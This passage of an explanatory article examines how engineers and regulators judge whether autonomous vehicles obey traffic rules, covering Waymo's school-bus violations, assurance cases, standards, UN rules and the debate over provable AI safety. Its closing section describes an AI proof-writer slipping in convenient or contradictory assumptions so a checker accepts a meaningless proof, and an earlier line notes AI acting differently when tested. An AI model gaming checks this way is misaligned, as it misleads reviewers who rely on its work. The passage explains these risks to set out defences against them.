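The rollout can't explain the later violations. Education Week (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. More violations followed on 12 and 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, added another violation, from 25 March, to its inquiry.

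Koopman quotes a district police official who put the total at 24, five more than in November. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, one would expect nine new violations in the roughly six school weeks between the two counts. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer. This is too little data to establish that the fix helped, let alone that it solved the problem.

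### A question for a person in Michigan

The violation on 12 January was unusual because a remote assistant's mistake caused it. At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an Austin street. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

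Remote assistants give Waymo's cars advice but don't steer them. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that about 70 work at any one time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that the qualifications and response times of remote assistants differ widely between companies, and that companies disclose little about how they use these assistants.

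For verification, an assistant who answers such a question counts as another sensor with an error rate. Suppose a car asks for help in 1 of every 50 encounters with a signalling bus, and the assistant wrongly answers "No" in 1 of every 200 of those cases. These mistakes alone cause 1 violation in 10,000 encounters, which is the whole allowance in the claim above.

A designer can limit the damage by treating the two answers differently. "Yes" alone could keep the car stopped, while "No" could release it only if the car's own cameras also showed no active signal. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what criteria decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus, and what part remote assistants play. The recall report, filed a week later, doesn't mention remote assistance.

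### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether a recall's fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also examine what caused the incidents. It has not yet found the fix inadequate.

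Waymo's school bus incidents could have become less frequent after the software fix, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The known incidents before the fix span about eight weeks, while the period after it could be much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to one. The actual totals could show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA has kept them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

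Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. If that is right, it is evidence of progress. On the earlier assumption of 1,000 encounters a week in Austin, 20 school weeks without a citation would put the rate of cited violations below about 0.15 per 1,000 encounters, compared with 1.5 per 1,000 the previous autumn. This estimate also assumes that no software update during those weeks affected how the cars treat buses.

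Citations undercount violations. The first known violation led to no citation, and buses without cameras don't record violations at all. A company can run the formal school-bus rule on its cars' logs and count the times a car moved when it should have stayed still. But the logs omit any bus the car didn't recognise, so the company also needs an independent check.

Comparing the two records gives a rough estimate of how many violations are missing from both. Suppose the logs contain 20 violations, the bus cameras recorded 15, and 10 appear in both. The logs then contain two-thirds of the violations the cameras recorded. If they contain the same share of all violations, the true total is 30, and five are in neither record. The estimate is too low if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, make violations hard to detect from both the car and the bus.

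### Are human drivers worse?

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In a one-day survey in 2026, 101,334 US bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes, according to *School Buses Are Back* from Washington State's education agency (OSPI). That is about one for every two buses. Based on the survey, the national total is an estimated 38.4 million a year (School Bus Fleet, 2026). In Austin, all drivers together illegally pass buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

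These figures can't be compared directly with Waymo's because they count passes per bus or per city, not per encounter. The survey implies that about 1.1% of vehicles pass illegally if each signalling bus meets 50 vehicles a day, or 0.11% if it meets 500. Waymo's illustrative rate for autumn 2025, 0.15%, lies between the two. The company's safety board reviewed human passing rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

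Koopman compares violations per car instead. In Austin, about 200 Waymo cars had 24 violations, a rate of 12%, compared with something like 1% for human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road all day. If it drives ten times as far as a private car, it meets roughly ten times as many buses, which accounts for most of the difference.

His point about repetition is stronger. The district found that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not receive a second ticket. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault can recur in every car until the company corrects it, however many tickets it pays. Sharing software also allows a fix that works to reach the whole fleet in under two weeks.

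Waymo also cites its overall record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure is evidence about whether its cars make the streets safer, which may well be more important for the public, but like Tesla's collision rates, it doesn't show whether the cars obey a particular rule. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent driver in each specific situation, so a good average would not excuse a bad record around school buses.

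### Which link failed

The failures belong to different links in the chain from rule to machine:

| What happened | Link that failed |
|---|---|
| Stopped cars drove on to avoid obstructing a priority vehicle | Decision logic, after a mistaken prediction |
| The car in Atlanta drove around the bus | Perception, if Waymo's explanation is right |
| Cars passed buses after the assurance of 5 November | Possibly the running software, if they lacked the update |
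| A remote assistant answered "No" on 12 January | Perception, with a person as the sensor |
| Some cars passed buses without stopping at all | Not known |
| Most of the other violations after the fix | Not known |

The fault described in the recall involves at least two errors. The software incorrectly predicted that the car was in the way, and it ranked two driving duties in the wrong order. In describing the remedy, Waymo mentions only the ranking. Correcting the ranking is the more reliable repair because the car should then stay put even when the prediction is wrong, but it won't work if the car fails to detect the bus's signals.

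The cars that never stopped are harder to explain, because the recall describes cars that were "stopped or stopping". Koopman writes that in many videos the cars do not visibly stop or even slow down, and School Transportation News reports that the district's transport director said the same of some cars. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus, misjudged which lanes the law covers, or braked too late. Each failure would need a different test and repair.

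Waymo hasn't said in the recall report which parts of the system were learned. The new prediction method may be a neural network, and the rule about priority vehicles may be ordinary code, but the report doesn't establish either. Koopman speculates that a switch to end-to-end learning might be responsible. The distinction matters to an outside assessor because engineers can read and exhaustively check a hand-written ranking of duties, but would need a network verifier or a great many tests to check a learned one.

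NHTSA has requested much of the missing information. It asked how often each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, how the system detects and classifies stopped buses, and what decisions led to each violation. Anyone could calculate a failure rate from the number of encounters, and the software versions would allow a separate rate for each release.

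### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's cars have broken other simple rules. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall that June after several cars drove past ramp closures into work sites. A car might do this because it doesn't recognise the barrier, or because it recognises it and still chooses the closed route. As with the school buses, the behaviour would look the same, but engineers would need to improve perception to fix the first fault and change how the car ranks its rules to fix the second.

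A closed ramp is easier to exclude from the operating conditions than a school bus. Road authorities often know about a closure in advance, and it stays in one place, so an operator can mark it on the map and route cars around it. A bus stops for only a minute or so, so avoiding it requires timetables or live tracking, and the car still needs a safe response to an unexpected bus.

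## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A manufacturer that has followed every step so far has a formula, several proofs, records of thousands of encounters and a signed software build. Each supports part of the claim that the car obeys its rule, but someone still has to decide whether together they support the whole claim. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that person to examine. Car regulators usually call it a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

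### Claims, arguments and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "The car is safe around school buses" is too vague. A better claim is that in Austin, in the weather for which the car is approved, it stays stopped for a signalling school bus until something permits it to proceed, failing in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

The argument splits this claim into smaller ones, with reasons why they are together enough to establish it. It keeps splitting claims until a piece of evidence, such as a proof, a test record or an inspection, directly supports each one. The case also lists its assumptions, which are conditions the argument uses but doesn't support, such as a limit on how steep the street is.

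Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, the reasoning that splits them into smaller claims, and evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe its use for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle has no GPS, relies on sonar, and drifts with currents that its designers can only partly predict. The evidence included simulations and verification of both the neural networks that interpret the sonar images and parts of the closed loop.

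A reason to doubt a step is called a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, such as a video of the car passing a bus. Others concern the evidence, for example if the people who labelled the recordings overlooked some buses. The evidence may also be accurate but fail to support the claim, as when all the recordings come from an older software version. For each defeater, the manufacturer can supply more evidence, narrow the claim, or admit that the doubt remains.

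Listing doubts matters because the people who write an assurance case usually want approval. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

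### A case for staying stopped

Suppose that a car's perception system reports to a hand-written decision module, which tells a small neural network when to hold the car still. A short case for the claim about Austin might look like this:

| Link | Evidence offered | What it assumes | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula means what the rule means | Traffic lawyers and bus drivers have reviewed it, and a checker found no conflict with the car's other rules | The car stays in Texas and the law doesn't change | What should the car do if an ambulance is behind it? |
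| The decision module picks the right action | A model checker tried every reading and never saw the module release the car too early | No other component can make the car move | Can a remote assistant or a backup program bypass the module? |
| The network computes the intended function | A verifier proved that the network brakes firmly whenever the module orders it to hold | The network's other inputs stay within the ranges in the proof | Did an independent checker confirm the proof? |
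| Network and car keep the rule over time | A closed-loop proof shows that the speed stays below 0.1 metres per second | The slope is at most 10% and the brakes deliver a stated force | What happens on a steeper street, or with a full load? |
| Perception delivers true beliefs | In 29,956 independent recorded stops, it never reported too early that the signals had ended | Future stops resemble the recorded ones | How many stops were at dusk, in rain or near an unusual bus? |
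| The running software matches what the analysts studied | Engineers bounded the rounding error, and the car runs only the signed build | The signature covers the weights, the libraries and the scaling code | Do all the other rows refer to this version? |

The case covers only staying stopped. The duty to stop, which has its own formula, also needs its own case.

A reviewer also has to check that the rows fit together. The formula releases the car as soon as the bus's signals end, so a single false report that they have ended is enough to let it go. Suppose the manufacturer had instead offered evidence that perception is right in 99.9% of video frames. If a stop lasts 30 seconds and perception reports ten times a second, it makes 300 reports. With independent errors, the chance of at least one false report is:

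1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26

The car could then drive off too early in about a quarter of its stops, even though the accuracy figure is correct and the model checker found no fault in the decision module. Developers could change the module to wait until perception has reported no signal for three seconds, but they would then have to run the model checker on the new version.

Even a flawless proof may not be enough if one of its assumptions is slightly in doubt. Suppose the reviewer is 99% sure that nothing can bypass the decision module, and thinks that if something can, the car will drive off in 1 encounter out of 100. The expected failure rate from this doubt alone is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is all that the claim allows. More work on the proof wouldn't lower that rate, so the manufacturer would do better to inspect the wiring and software for other ways to release the brakes.

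Engineers also have to update the case when the car changes. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating the specifications that connect a machine's components as versioned documents and revising them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

### What standards and regulators require

In certification, an independent body determines whether a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues call this a legal rather than a scientific assessment. The body usually relies on standards, in which panels of experts set out how to show compliance. Most standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

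Three standards matter most for automated cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but its software mistakes a school bus for a delivery van. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer.

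None of the three requires a formal proof, but according to Fink and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends formal verification for high-risk systems, as do two broader documents, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. These documents also recommend dividing the work of writing a specification. A safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into definite limits, and a formal-methods expert translates those into logic. They repeat the process until the specification is precise and valid. However, the safety engineer often can't read the final formula and has to rely on the expert's explanation.

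#### The United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads that their cars drive at least as safely as a competent human and comply with traffic rules. That summary doesn't mention formal proof. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and keep monitoring their cars in service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that auditors will check the safety management system.

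The rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This suits a learned controller, since no short list of tests could cover its behaviour, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the reviewer's skill. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance for reviewers on interpreting the rules was still being revised in September 2026.

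The same text forms part of two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a government authority approves each type of vehicle, and the other member countries accept that approval without further checks. In January, Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive approvals. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting approval. One weak authority could therefore let a poorly reviewed car into dozens of countries.

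The 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start bringing some or all of the rules into its national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't. Manufacturers in the United States currently certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly investigates afterwards, as it did with Waymo. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA sent the UN drafting group a document whose possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and obeying the laws of several jurisdictions.

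Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News gave a date about a month after the vote, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes François Guichard, secretary of the working party that proposed them, as expecting January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

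#### Aircraft and industrial plant

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its requirements. In a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, including defined requirements, representative data, robustness tests, monitoring in service, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. The paper doesn't mention formal proof, although EASA explored formal methods for machine learning in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

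EASA's earlier guidance covered systems that assist people or act under their oversight. A draft released in June extended it to machines that may operate with nobody present and to reinforcement learning. The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

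Companies also need a recognised way to meet such requirements. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a standard for this, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. If aviation authorities accept it as a "means of compliance", companies can show that they meet the authorities' requirements by following it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026, set after a consultation on the draft drew extensive comments.

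Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process industries such as chemical plants, doesn't consider neural networks at all. A plant can still use a network to save energy, but an engineer would have no accepted way under that standard to justify using one for emergency shutdown. The usual solution is to use a conventional safety system as a shield.

The table summarises the position. "Not mentioned" refers to the issuing body's published summary, since the full text may discuss formal methods.

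| Document | Status | Formal proof | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Not required | The manufacturer, or an assessor it hires |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Not required | The manufacturer and an independent assessor |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Recommended for high-risk systems | The manufacturer, or an assessor it hires |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (1958 agreement) | Adopted June 2026, expected to apply from January 2027 | Not mentioned | The approval authority of one member country |
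| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998 agreement) | Adopted June 2026, awaiting national decisions | Not mentioned | Depends on national law |
| EASA's specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025 | Not mentioned | EASA or a national aviation authority |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Publication planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Not mentioned | An aviation authority, if it accepts the standard |
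| IEC 61511 | In use | Neural networks not considered | A team with at least one senior member from outside the project |

#### Approvals so far

None of these documents names a learned controller that an authority has certified based on a formal proof. ACAS Xu isn't an example, even though researchers have often verified its neural networks, because the aviation industry's standard for it uses the large tables of scores that the networks were designed to compress.

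In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157. The system let a car drive itself in heavy traffic on German motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver ready to take over. The approval applied to the system as a whole, so it doesn't establish any particular property of a neural network inside it.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

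Some researchers want proof to play a much larger part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The car in a crosswind is a small example. Its world model includes a limit on how fast the wind can change, its specification is to stay on the road, and the proof covers any number of steps.

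The main argument for proof is that it covers every situation in the model, while tests only sample a machine's behaviour. A more capable and general AI system can get into more situations that nobody has tested, and it might even behave differently when it detects a test. Proponents accept that no model is exact, but they argue that a model can allow for a wide range of conditions, for example by assuming only that the wind stays below a certain speed, and that a runtime monitor can switch to a safe backup when conditions fall outside that range.

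Critics reply that building an accurate model is the hard part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for most of the dangers people worry about, nobody can model the physical world or measure its starting state well enough for a proof to mean much. Engineers have good equations for brakes, but none that predict what a crowd will do or how a new chemical will affect a human body. Krentsel and colleagues' argument about open worlds supports this view, since no proof can show that its own model has left nothing out.

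Widening the model doesn't fully answer this objection, because a model that allows almost anything leaves little to prove. The car with the braking shield, for example, needs this distance to stop from speed *v* on a dry road:

0.2*v* + *v*²/10

If the model includes only children who step out at least 8 metres ahead, the car can drive at 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour) and provably never hit a child. If a child may step out half a metre ahead, the limit falls to 1.4 metres per second, which is walking pace. The second proof is more trustworthy, but the car would be too slow to sell. The first allows a useful speed only because it assumes children won't step out any closer, and no proof can establish that assumption.

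Proponents can answer that people can change the environment to fit the model. A fence along the pavement would make the 8-metre assumption reasonable, and the car would not need to recognise a school bus's flashing lights if the bus broadcast its status by radio. Industry already does this when it puts robots in cages. But such changes are expensive in a city, and somebody still has to check that the fence is intact.

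The two sides disagree in large part because they have different ranges of rules in mind. The physics of "remain stopped" is easy, since a verifier only needs to model a stationary car on a slope, and the proof can be as reliable as one about any other brake. Perception is the difficult part, and the available evidence about it is statistical. Verifying a rule such as "never cause serious harm" would require a model of people and of everything that could hurt them, and the critics seem right that nobody is close to having one. The proponents have the stronger case for a warehouse robot or a drug pump with a few measurable limits.

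The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency. It was set up to build languages for writing world models, tools for checking proofs about them, and AI systems that could help with both. Its early grants funded mathematical theory and trial applications. None of the regulators' documents described above relies on the programme or calls for a guarantee of this kind.

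### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write long formal proofs like the one about the antibiotic device, which few control engineers can do. A theorem prover checks every step and rejects the proof if one is wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI. A manufacturer could therefore afford proofs that used to cost too much, and could have an AI repair them after every software update. An AI could also search for barrier certificates.

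In its paper, EASA proposes that an AI tool a company uses in its own work may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should need approval if people rely on the output without such a check. On that principle, an AI that wrote a proof might not need approval, but the program that checked the proof would need it.

The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If an AI's task is to get a proof accepted, adding a convenient assumption may be the easiest way to succeed. The crosswind proof fails if the wind can change by more than 2.25 units in a step. An AI could complete it by assuming that the wind never changes by more than 1. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't apply in a storm with larger changes. Contradictory assumptions are worse because any conclusion follows from them. If one line requires the wind to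 change by less than 1 and another requires it to change by more than 2, the checker would accept a proof that every car stays on the road.

Reviewers can guard against a misleading AI-written proof without reading it. People should write or approve the theorem and its assumptions before the AI starts, and theorem provers can list every unproved assumption that the finished proof uses. Engineers can also substitute an obviously bad controller, such as one that always steers left. If the AI can still prove that the car stays on the road, the theorem doesn't mean what the engineers thought.

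AI can also write the specification and the world model, which makes errors in them easier to make and possibly harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues propose that engineers check that every AI-written specification has correct syntax and consistent types, contains no contradictions, links to a stated requirement, and agrees with the machine's observed behaviour. These checks catch many mistakes but not all. Suppose an AI translates "remain stopped while the red lights flash" into a formula but leaves out the Texas exception that lets a car proceed when the bus driver signals it to. If no bus driver gave that signal in the recorded encounters, the formula still passes every check.
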